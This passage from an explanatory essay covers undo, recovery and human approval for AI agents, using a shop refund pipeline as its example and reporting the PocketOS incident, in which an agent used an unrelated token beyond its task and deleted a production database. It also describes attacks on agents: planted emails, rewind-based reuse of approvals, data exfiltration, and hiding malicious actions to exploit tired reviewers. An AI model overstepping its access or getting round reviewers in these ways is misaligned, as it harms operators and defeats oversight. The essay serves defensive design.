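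*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 public tools and found that software development accounted for 67% of the tools but 90% of the downloads. Download counts don't show how often agents call a tool. Anthropic sampled real calls but couldn't link them into whole runs, so it couldn't count the runs that contained an irreversible action.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the shop's agent posts on its public page that the smoking lamps are safe, and a worker deletes the post ten minutes later. Deleting the post restores the page, but some customers have already read it and may act on it. A correction helps only those who see it. *Task-State Governance* recommends that an undo screen mark the effects it can't reverse, so that nobody assumes restoring the page reversed them all.

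A payment can also cause harm that a refund doesn't undo. Suppose the agent charges the wrong customer €600 for a sofa and the shop returns the money two days later. If the customer's rent payment bounced in between, they may owe a fee that the €600 doesn't cover. *Can You Undo It?* treats the remaining difference as acceptable if the actor, here the shop, accepts it. It would be fairer to ask the customer, who bears the cost.

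If an agent reads a private file and emails its contents to a supplier, a backup can't help, because the file is still intact and the damage is that someone outside now has the information. A gate is therefore most useful before the email is sent. Even a web request that seems only to read a page can leak data if the agent puts private text in the URL.

Time alone can also make an action irreversible. If deleted tickets stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, a worker who notices a wrong deletion on day 29 can restore the ticket in seconds, but by day 31 it is gone unless there is another backup. The shop should compare the undo window with how long mistakes usually take to notice. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false police tip, so a 30-day window would have closed six weeks before the discovery.

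### Whether reversible actions need prior approval

Many designs let agents take reversible actions without asking. *Can You Undo It?* suggests that an agent carry out R1 actions and notify someone afterwards. Claude Code's auto mode takes a similar approach to edits inside the project folder. The argument for this approach has four premises:

1. Someone will notice a mistake in time.
2. Someone will be able to undo it.
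3. The mistake will do little harm in the meantime.
4. Actions that are reversible one at a time will stay reversible in combination.

If all four hold, asking for approval takes time and prevents almost no lasting harm. It also adds another prompt to the long series in which Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The argument is convincing for an action such as labeling a ticket, because staff see the label the same day, anyone can remove it and no customer depends on it.

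When a mistake looks like good work, the step most likely to fail is noticing it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 39% of silent defects. If the shop noticed wrong changes at that rate and its undo worked for 90% of those it noticed, it would reverse about 35% of all wrong changes. Prior approval might do no better, since people who miss an error afterwards may well miss it beforehand. A notification also protects the shop only if someone reads it, and at Knight Capital 97 emails went unread.

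The person who notices an agent's mistake may not be able to undo it. If the agent changes the wrong customer's delivery address, that customer may be the first to find out but can't edit the shop's records. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and one described how an affected person could challenge it, whereas 40 clearly described how the agent used its tools. Their conclusion covers only publicly visible information. Companies may have unpublished recovery procedures, but an affected customer would have trouble finding them.

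An action that can be fully undone can still cause serious harm before anyone undoes it. If the agent closes the smoking-lamp ticket on Friday evening, a worker can reopen it unchanged on Monday with one click, but the customer may have used the other two lamps all weekend. The shop needs a separate rule for such cases, based on how quickly harm can occur.

Schemes that classify one call at a time have the most trouble with combinations of calls. The Model Context Protocol blog points out that a tool for searching emails is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. An attacker can steal data when an agent has access to private information, reads text from outsiders and can send messages out. Two of those three abilities involve only reading, which many systems allow without approval.

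Even without an attacker, changes that are reversible individually can be irreversible together. Suppose the shop has its old tickets in a database and a copy in a backup. If the agent deletes the backup, it can make a new one from the database, and if it deletes the tickets from the database, it can restore them from the backup. If it does both, the tickets are gone. Taking the lowest score, as Kang and colleagues do, doesn't solve this if the agent proposes both deletions together, because their software checks the whole sequence against the current state and doesn't simulate the state after the first deletion. Checking again just before the second deletion would show that no other copy remains.

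## Error recovery: returning a pipeline to a sound state

Being able to undo each action separately isn't enough to recover from a failed run, because someone also has to work out which actions to undo and in what order. Recovery has five stages. After Friday's €100 refund for the €60 lamp, they might go like this:

1. **Notice the error.** A worker sees on Monday that the agent paid too much.
2. **Stop further steps.** Staff suspend the payment tool, so the agent can't repeat the mistake on the next email.
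3. **Find what the error affected.** Staff search the log for other overpayments, and for emails or accounts that contain the wrong amount.
4. **Restore or compensate.** Staff correct the accounts and ask the customer to return €40.
5. **Resume without repeating effects.** The pipeline goes back to the waiting tickets and doesn't pay anyone twice.

Operators usually have to stop a pipeline before they diagnose the fault. Knight Capital's losses grew while its engineers looked for the fault, because their router was still trading. But a sudden stop can also do damage, for example if it comes after the bank has paid but before the shop has recorded the payment.

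Finding what an error affected requires a trustworthy log and a way to trace which later steps used the wrong result. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a design for multi-agent systems, keeps a graph in which each action is a node and each dependency is a link. When an action fails, the software follows the links and rolls back or replans only the steps that depended on it. If the agent misread one order's price, the shop could leave Friday's other 299 refunds alone, but the graph wouldn't show whether the customer had already spent the incorrect refund.

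### How errors accumulate

If each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 99% per step, a twenty-step run succeeds only about 82% of the time (0.99<sup>20</sup>). The shop's six-step pipeline would succeed about 94% of the time, so at 300 refunds a day, about 18 runs would still fail.

Recovery can make a long run much more reliable. Suppose each step has a 99% chance of success, and software detects every failure and retries the step once with the same chance. Each step then succeeds 99.99% of the time, and all twenty steps in a run succeed 99.8% of the time. If the software detects only half of the failures, the run succeeds about 90% of the time, and further retries barely improve it. In a long run, better error detection can therefore help more than additional retries.

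Real errors aren't independent. If a model misreads the order number at the start, every later step may run correctly on the wrong order. When errors cluster this way, more runs are error-free than the formula predicts, but each bad run contains more to repair.

### What a checkpoint saves

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run's state. If a 20-step run fails at step 18, starting again repeats 17 completed steps. With a checkpoint after every fifth step, the pipeline can resume from the state saved after step 15 and repeat only steps 16 and 17.

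The most recent checkpoint may already contain the error. If the agent accepted the false line about a supervisor's clearance at step 3 and nobody noticed until step 18, the checkpoints at steps 5, 10 and 15 all contain the mistake. A checkpoint also restores only the pipeline's own state. After a return to step 15, the agent's records show no payment at step 16, but the customer still has the money.

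### Sagas: compensating in reverse order

Inside one database, software can group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The shop can't group its order record and a bank payment this way, because the bank runs its own systems. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a looser arrangement, the saga, which divides a long task into small steps that each take effect immediately and pairs every step with a compensating action. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) writes the steps as T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, …, T<sub>n</sub> and the compensations as C<sub>1</sub>, C<sub>2</sub>, …, C<sub>n</sub>. If step T<sub>j</sub> fails, the software runs C<sub>j−1</sub>, …, C<sub>2</sub>, C<sub>1</sub>.

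The part of the refund pipeline that changes something could look like this:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| T<sub>1</sub> | Mark the lamp as refunded in the order record | Remove the mark |
| T<sub>2</sub> | Pay €60 | Cancel the pending payment |
| T<sub>3</sub> | Email the customer | Send a correction |
| T<sub>4</sub> | Close the ticket | Reopen it |

Suppose a customer mistyped the order number and the pipeline refunded somebody else's lamp. At T<sub>3</sub> the email step fails because the customer's address doesn't match the order. The software cancels the payment, then removes the mark that records the refund, and passes the ticket to staff. If it removed the mark first, another run could treat the lamp as unrefunded and pay again while the first payment was still pending.

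Compensation can also fail. If the money has already arrived, C<sub>2</sub> no longer works, and the mark should stay in place until a person has sorted out the payment.

Going backwards is also sometimes the wrong response. If T<sub>3</sub> failed only because the email server was down for a minute, the saga would cancel a valid refund. Retrying the email would be better. For each kind of failure, the engineer has to decide whether the pipeline should go back or carry on.

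Chang and Geng adapt the saga to agents. Their system stores completed actions, compensations and dependencies outside the model, so recovery doesn't depend on the model keeping track of them. In March 2025 they gave four models planning problems with a disruption partway through. In one, friends are travelling to a wedding when, at 1:00, an accident triples journey times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leaving for the airport after 1:00, although in the original schedule the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that lost track of completed payments in this way might make them again.

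The experiment is better evidence of the problem than of SagaLLM's ability to solve it. Chang and Geng give worked examples but no success rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also call the plan from OpenAI's o1 feasible, and that plan got everyone to the wedding in time for the photographs. Much stronger models have since replaced all four models.

### Why a retry needs a request number

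Suppose the shop asks the bank to pay a customer €60 and gets no answer. The shop can't tell whether the request never arrived or the bank paid and its answer got lost. In the first case the shop should send the request again, but in the second, doing so would pay the customer twice.

The usual remedy is to attach a unique number to the request. The bank stores the numbers it has processed. If one arrives a second time, the bank returns the original result and moves no money. This works only if every retry carries the same number, so the software has to create and save it before the first attempt.

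*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how agents can break this protection. In its example, an agent makes up a reference number, pays Bob $500 and then crashes. The software restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent writes the request again with a new number, so the bank treats it as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total. Removing deliberate randomness from the model doesn't solve the problem, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

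The researchers tested this with Claude Code's software running a Qwen model and a simulated bank. All ten runs that were restored from a checkpoint paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. This result is consistent with a true rate as low as 74%. The researchers put the checkpoint just before the payment, where it would do the most harm, so the test shows that the failure happens but doesn't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

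Users' reports suggest that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues found problems with repeated or leftover effects in 12 agent frameworks. These included repeated charges in n8n and resent emails in CrewAI. None of the 12 guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

Someone can also cause the failure on purpose. A payee who controls a service that the agent uses can crash the agent after each payment so that it pays again. An employee can misuse the rewind feature to reuse an approval. In the shop, a manager might issue a single-use code for one exceptional refund. After the agent has used the code, the employee rewinds the agent to when it received the code and has it refund a different order. In the experiment, this worked both times when the server checked only that the code was genuine, but failed every time when the server kept a list of used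 codes.

ACRFence, the proposed defence, records every irreversible tool call. After a restore, a second model compares each new call with the record. If the call is the same in substance, the agent receives the recorded result and the call isn't run again. If the amount or recipient differs, the software blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run. Zheng and colleagues haven't yet built or tested it, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be fooled.

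A simpler option for the shop is to have code derive the request number from the order and the item, so that a restored agent gets the same number however it words the request. An engineer must then define in advance what counts as the same payment, which is easy for refunds but harder for an agent with hundreds of tools. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) addresses the problem in the layer that saves and reloads runs. It gives a machine-checked specification of how runs should resume, tests five frameworks against it, and provides a fix.

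### STRATUS: undo, then try again

Repairing a fault often takes several attempts, and a failed attempt can make the next one harder. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repairs cloud services without human help. Two of the agents detect and diagnose the fault with read-only access. A third attempts the repair, and a fourth undoes failed attempts.

Before each attempt, the system records the current state and a severity score:

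μ = *w*<sub>1</sub>|A| + *w*<sub>2</sub>|V| + *w*<sub>3</sub>|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service commitments, |L| the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* set how much each matters. The repair agent may then run up to 20 commands. If severity is higher afterwards, or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands from last to first; otherwise the changes stay. In one of the paper's examples, a bad software version raises severity from 15 to 30, and undoing the attempt returns it to 15.

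The undo agent works through a list of recorded changes without using judgement. The system refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Using GPT-4o, STRATUS repaired nine of 13 simulated cloud failures. It repaired two when allowed only one attempt, and three when it could try again but not undo its earlier attempts. Thirteen cases are few, but the pattern is consistent with failed repairs getting in the way of later ones. STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems on a second benchmark, but that result means less because in eight of them it exploited artificial faults that disappeared when it restarted the failing component.

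Chen and colleagues prove that severity never ends up above its starting level, provided that only one agent makes changes at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. They concede that perfect undo remains difficult in practice. The proof covers only the states before and after an attempt, so it leaves out the disruption that customers of a real service would have experienced while severity stood at 30. The score counts only alerts, commitments and machines, so a repair that silently lost some data could pass.

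### Atomix: hold the irreversible steps back

Delaying actions that can't be undone also makes recovery easier. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) puts a layer of software between agents and their tools. The layer runs reversible actions immediately but holds irreversible ones, such as emails and transfers, until the whole group of steps has finished and no earlier conflicting work is outstanding. If a step fails, the layer discards the held actions and compensates for the ones that ran.

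The researchers tested this with a workflow that should have been abandoned 500 times, each time before an email went out.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classified | 300 |
| Restarting from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

All the methods still sent the 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques also reached zero, though they needed more code for each tool. The 300 shows that relying on draft reversibility labels is risky, since one wrong label removed most of the protection.

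Atomix stood out less at recovering from ordinary faults. When 30% of tool calls failed, it completed 17 of 30 simulated retail tasks without leftover or duplicate effects. Restarting from a checkpoint completed 16, and the six other methods completed at most two each. The 30% failure rate is a stress test, far above what a shop should expect in normal operation.

Even if the shop holds a payment and an email until the end of a run, it has to release one before the other, and the second can still fail. The layer also controls only the calls that pass through it, so an agent that can send its own web requests can bypass it.

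Mechanisms like these remain uncommon. A June 2026 survey found that 27 of the 435 works it covered, about 6%, exposed any rollback mechanism. The case for using one also rests on little evidence. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, lists rolling back agents' actions as a supported practice but cites only STRATUS as evidence.

### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

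PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its main database to a coding agent one Friday afternoon. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the company that hosted the database, gave its account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together they give this sequence:

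1. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate area for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, and settled on deleting a volume (a unit of storage on Railway) to fix it.
3. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.
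4. The agent sent one deletion request to Railway's programming interface (API). Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the production volume at once. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.
5. The volume's backups vanished from view with it. PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old.
6. On Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.
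7. Railway recovered the data. Crane announced this on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026).
8. Railway changed its API so that a deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours.

The two accounts agree on which request deleted the data and that it had no undo. They differ over the backups. Crane wrote, before the recovery, that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and quoted its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab replies that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. The recovery shows that a usable copy existed, though Abdelwahab doesn't say which one Railway used. For more than 30 hours, Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, so the copy was of no use to PocketOS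 during that time.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane claims that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but the creation page didn't make the choice obvious. Both complaints may be fair. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit access to a workspace, a project or an environment. That would protect other projects, but it wouldn't restrict a token to managing domains.

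The behaviour of the endpoint the agent used was no secret, though Abdelwahab's term for it, "legacy endpoint", suggests it had been forgotten. Railway (2025) had announced a way to recover deleted volumes the previous August, but the API still lacked it eight months later. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for a copy of a volume from before 13 April. An employee answered that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to the dashboard, and that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

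Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane says the rules existed, but the confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

The five powers over the deletion were in several hands:

| Power | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Setting the options | Railway, which designed the API and the tokens, and PocketOS, which created this token and left it where the agent could find it |
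| Choosing | The model |
| Authorising | No person. Railway's API treated the token as permission |
| Stopping | Formally, whoever was running the agent. In practice nobody, given nine seconds |
| Reversing | Railway alone, from copies PocketOS couldn't reach |

The 48-hour window gives the customer a share of the last power. It would have been enough in this case, since Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. It would not cover a deletion at six on a Friday evening that staff discover at nine on Monday, 63 hours later. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) presents the delay as a protection against a runaway script or an overeager agent, and it does protect against both if someone notices the deletion in time.

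### Who should direct recovery

The PocketOS deletion happened while the agent was trying to fix an error, which is a good reason not to give an agent unlimited authority over repairs. A model can read a long log in seconds and propose a repair before a person has opened the file. But if a false assumption led it to cause the error, it may rely on the same assumption in the repair. Abdelwahab writes, without offering data, that an agent that has made a mistake "tends to keep going", whereas a person stops and asks for help. People don't always stop, though; Knight Capital's engineers kept going and spread the fault to seven more servers.

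A fixed procedure isn't affected by the agent's mistaken belief and runs the same way every time, so it works well for undoing recorded changes, as in STRATUS. It works poorly for diagnosis because it covers only failures that an engineer foresaw. For example, a saga can follow its instructions correctly and still cancel a valid refund because the email server is down.

People can handle problems nobody foresaw, but they may lack the necessary knowledge or access. Crane knew which bookings mattered but couldn't reach the storage, and Railway's staff, who could, had no way to know which customers were standing at which rental desk. By the time the lost data was recovered, PocketOS had been running for days on the three-month-old copy, so replacing that copy with the recovered database would have erased anything added in the meantime.

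Dividing recovery by stage makes more sense than putting one party in charge of all of it. Any worker, model or piece of code in the shop should be able to stop payments, since a mistaken stop only delays some refunds. A model that didn't take part in the run can search for the cause with read-only access. Code can then run the compensations an engineer has written and tested. A person who knows the business should make the decisions that affect outsiders, such as whether to ask the lamp customer for €40 back.

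That person should also decide when to resume. If the doctored email is still in the queue, a restored agent will read it again without remembering the first time, and may well pay another €100. A request number derived from the order and item would stop that second payment, but it would not stop a payment prompted by the same trick in an email about a different lamp.

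## Deciding which steps need a person

How much of a loss the shop can recover afterwards affects how much it should spend on checking beforehand. It pays to have a person review an action when

*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches the error, *r* the share of the loss that the shop could recover later, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of the review. The left side is the average loss that one review prevents. It includes 1 − *r* because catching an error saves only the part of the loss that the shop could not recover later.

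The figures below are all assumed. The cost of €1.50 is three minutes' work by someone who costs the shop €30 an hour.

| | A refund | An email that may expose another customer's data |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of an error | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| *d*, chance of catching it | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *r*, share recoverable later | 0.5 | 0 |
| *L*, loss from an error | €80 | €5,000 |
| Value of one review | €0.64 | €8.00 |
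| *c*, cost of one review | €1.50 | €1.50 |

Reviewing all 300 of a day's refunds would cost €450 and prevent €192 of losses. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent only €0.80 of losses per refund, and each review costs €1.50. The email is a tenth as likely as a refund to be wrong, but reviewing it is worth more than five times what the review costs.

The result for the email depends heavily on the reviewer. If *d* is 0.136, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, a review is worth €1.36, which is less than it costs. The break-even value of *d* is *c* / (*p*(1 − *r*)*L*), or 0.15. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting a similar number for whole workflows, the lowest reviewer success rate at which the system still meets its reliability target. The shop could measure its own *d* with planted errors and compare it with the break-even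 value.

### What the simple rule leaves out

Reviewers also stop actions that were fine, and every action waits while they decide. If *f* is the chance that a reviewer blocks a correct action, *B* the cost of that mistake and *D* the cost of the delay, review pays when

*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* + *D*

Suppose the reviewer blocks 5% of correct emails, each wrong block costs €10 in extra work, and the delay costs €0.50 per email. The right side then rises from €1.50 to about €2.50, and the break-even value of *d* rises from 0.15 to 0.25. The careful reviewer is still worth having. In some cases, though, delay is the biggest concern. A warning about smoking lamps that waits from Friday evening to Monday for approval could do more harm than any mistake in its wording.

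The probabilities are uncertain too. By the same calculation as for clean refunds, the shop can conclude from 300 emails without a known leak only that *p* is probably below about 1%. The review is worth €40 if *p* is 0.01 and €0.80 if *p* is 0.0002. The shop can't tell from its own record which value is closer to the truth, so it needs other evidence, such as tests designed to provoke a leak.

Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the errors that cost most may be the hardest to catch. Suppose half of all errors are obvious, cost €100 and get caught 90% of the time, while the other half are hidden, cost €9,900 and get caught 10% of the time. Multiplying the average loss of €5,000 by the average detection rate of 50% gives a saving of €2,500 per error, but review actually saves an average of €540.

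The rule fails altogether for losses the shop could not survive. An error with a chance of one in ten million and a cost of €5 million has an average cost of €0.50, so under the rule, a review isn't worth doing if it costs more than that. But a single such error would bankrupt a shop with €200,000 in the bank. The shop also couldn't confirm the probability, because that would take about 30 million error-free runs, or 274 years at 300 a day. Chatrath and colleagues allow for this with an optional second condition, such as an upper limit on the probability of a named severe event. Removing the agent's access to whatever makes the loss possible would be safer for the shop than relying on a reviewer who sometimes misses things.

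The rule compares human review only with no review. If a line of code could detect 90% of emails containing another customer's details, *p* would fall to 0.0002, and human review would no longer be worthwhile. The shop should add the code first and then recalculate.

The calculation also depends on whose losses count. If the shop includes only its own costs, it might count only the cost of a €50 voucher for a leak that leads to a stalker finding a customer's home. When someone is attacking the agent, *p* also depends on the attacker's behaviour, because an attacker who learns which emails go unreviewed will use those.

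### When waiting is worth something

Some delays are valuable because they let new information arrive before the shop commits itself. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a paper by Claude Henry both made this argument about decisions such as whether to develop wild land. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "quasi-option value."

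Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. An owner can develop a piece of land now or later, and can't undo the development. Before the later choice, the owner learns what the land would be worth in each state. If *K* is the later value of having kept the land and *V* the later value of having developed it, the option value is

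E[max(*K*, *V*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*V*])

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is the average result of choosing after the information arrives, and the second is the result of choosing now on the basis of averages.

Suppose the shop's agent proposes deleting old tickets, which would save €20 in storage this month and €300 later. Next month an insurer will tell the shop whether it needs the tickets for a claim about the smoking lamps. There is a 10% chance that the shop will need them, in which case they are worth €2,000. Otherwise they are worth nothing. Based on what the shop knows today, deleting the tickets is worth €320 and keeping them for good is worth €200 on average, so it would delete them.

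If the shop waits, it can keep the tickets when the insurer needs them and delete them when it doesn't, which is worth 0.1 × €2,000 + 0.9 × €300 = €470. The option value is €470 − €300 = €170. After subtracting this month's €20, waiting is worth €150 more than deleting the tickets today. In the extended rule, *D* would be negative.

Fisher shows that the option value is never negative and doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. But it is zero if waiting brings no information that could change the decision. Holding an irreversible action overnight therefore has no option value if the supervisor will have the same facts in the morning.

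Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the 1974 argument assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone acts. The shop would learn little by waiting, because it can find out how its agent handles sofa refunds only by letting the agent handle some. It would learn more from a small trial with a low cap.

Doing nothing can also be irreversible. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids wasted spending but lets damage accumulate. It also describes a study of Costa Rican forests that found option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. The same is probably true of most steps in a refund pipeline.

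### Reviewers' attention as a budget

Reviewers tire as they review more actions, which lowers *d*. Several works from 2026 therefore treat attention as a limited resource. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. The test set contained 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen to be difficult. When the gate sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions.

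The result that more review can be less safe follows directly from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody has fitted the curve to real people. The simulation is still useful because it shows that the case for sending less to review depended on how quickly *d* falls. With a reviewer who never tires, and a missed catastrophe counted as 50 times worse than a false alarm, the policy with the lowest loss was to send almost everything.

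Attackers can also exploit reviewer fatigue. In the same simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. A gate that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack through 40% of the time, while one that sent 26% stopped it every time. With enough harmless actions, the attack got past the second gate too.

There is some evidence that real reviewers scrutinise code written by AI agents less over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found this decline alongside a rise in approval rates of 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of Copilot's code and 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. Better code could explain some of the extra approvals, but the study's analysis of reviewers' comments suggests habit more than well-founded trust.

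*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The shop's worker can fully check about 160 refunds a day, so the 161st should wait. False alarms also take up reviewers' time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take 500 hours.

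Once the shop knows how many claims it can review, it has to choose which ones. Suppose, as before, that one claim in five is an exception, and the agent gets 99% of ordinary claims and 80% of exceptions right. The shop wants 97% of all claims to end correctly and can review a fifth of them. If it reviews the exceptions, the worker has to get 89% of them right. If it picks claims at random, even a perfect worker can't reach the target.

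Chatrath and colleagues found the same effect in 750 clinical-audit cases, in which agents answered questions about patients' records. Two systems had almost equal accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching 76% would require people to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but only 29.6% of the second's, because the second system's stated confidence was a better guide to which cases needed review. The researchers assumed the reviewers' success rate rather than measuring it, so the real workload could be quite different.

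A person may have nothing to add to a case the model is uncertain about, so uncertainty isn't always the best basis for choosing which cases a person reviews. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tests a method that estimates where a person's answer would change the action and improve the result. At review limits from 5% to 50% of cases, the method produced better average results than two existing methods for deciding when to hand a case to a person. This approach fits the idea of effective control, since a review that could never change the action is wasted.

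Agents can use a similar calculation to decide when to ask a question. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have an agent ask its user only when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of the interruption. Across four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives.

The method did less well in a later customer-service test, *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026). Their adaptation of it took slightly more of the user's attention than unrestricted asking and completed less of the work. A plain limit of one to three questions per task worked better. It reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task score, though the average score still fell from 49.4 to 44.7 out of 100. The users were simulated and the questions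 mostly concerned preferences, so the results may not carry over to approving risky actions.

### Replaying approval policies on recorded runs

*Can You Undo It?* offers a rare comparison of approval policies on the same actions. It uses 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, on simulated office, banking, travel and customer-service tasks. For each tool call, it checks whether each policy would have required a person's approval.

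One policy required checking with a person about any call that could change something, and another only about high-severity calls. The session-aware policy combined the reversibility classes with the stricter rule for sending data out after an agent has read some.

Attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could link the attack to a particular action.

| Policy | Attack actions sent for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
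|---|---|---|
| High severity only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Any change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session-aware | 29 | 1,904 |

The session-aware policy covered 11 more attacks for nine more requests, which is a very good trade if the result holds up. The researchers had hypothesised that it would reduce the number of requests, but it did not. The extra coverage also depended entirely on modelling a web page fetch as a way for data to leak. When the researchers treated it as ordinary reading, coverage fell back to 18 attacks.

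A request for approval stops an attack only if the reviewer catches it. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of attacks, the session-aware policy would stop about four of the 29 attacks, and the policy covering any change would stop two or three. The replay couldn't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. Its most useful result for planning may be the reviewers' workload, which was about 1.6 requests per harmless run under either policy. Under the session-aware policy, only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished without interrupting anyone.

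### Where people belong

Requiring approval for every consequential action makes most sense when nobody can list in advance what might go wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that because developers build agents to be flexible, no test can cover every sequence of actions, so someone has to judge the actions as they happen. An approver can also stop a harmful step before it does any damage, which a later review can't. This argument is hard to rebut when there are only a few such actions a week.

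Yet the same paper largely extends Bainbridge's argument about lost skill to the people who supervise agents, and describes how the problem could reinforce itself. Companies may treat tired approvals as signs of success and train agents to produce plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present this last step as a risk and don't show that it has happened. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. Their remedies include breaks, rotation, and having reviewers record their own view first. All of these raise *c*, so they are practical only if people review fewer actions.

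When a person approves a plan or a set of limits, one decision covers many actions. If the shop's manager spends an hour setting and testing the €100 cap, that hour costs €30, or €0.10 for each of the first day's 300 refunds, and the cap works just as well at night. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a similar design, in which routine work continues without approval within declared limits and people review set checkpoints and unusual cases. Rejection rates in Claude Code suggest that people also engage more with plans than with single requests. But the approach protects the shop only if software enforces the limits, and only against problems that somebody foresaw, so the smoking lamp would pass every limit the shop has.

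Others would reserve human approval for irreversible actions. IMDA, Singapore's digital and media regulator, recommends it at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, with regular audits of whether the oversight still works. The more detailed default policy in *Can You Undo It?* lets an agent make restorable changes and report them afterwards. It requires approval or a pre-approved budget for compensable actions, requires approval each time for actions that are hard to recover from, and never lets an agent take irreversible actions on its own authority. This approach involves people where *r* is zero and where waiting may have an option value, and they should get few requests if irreversible actions are as rare as Anthropic's estimate of 0.8% suggests.

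But *r* is only one factor in the rule. If a typo in a thank-you email costs the shop €1 and occurs in 2% of emails, reviewing each email is worth less than two cents, even though the shop can't unsend it. The smoking-lamp ticket is the opposite case, so reversibility is useful as a first filter but not as the only one.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against building fully autonomous agents, which it defines as those that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. It sorts the claimed benefits and risks of agents under 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and safety. It concludes that the risks to people grow as users give up control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit to weigh against those risks. Supporters of full autonomy reply that such systems could compensate for human error or help with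 problems such as climate change and hunger. The paper answers that people should keep some control even over systems that capable.

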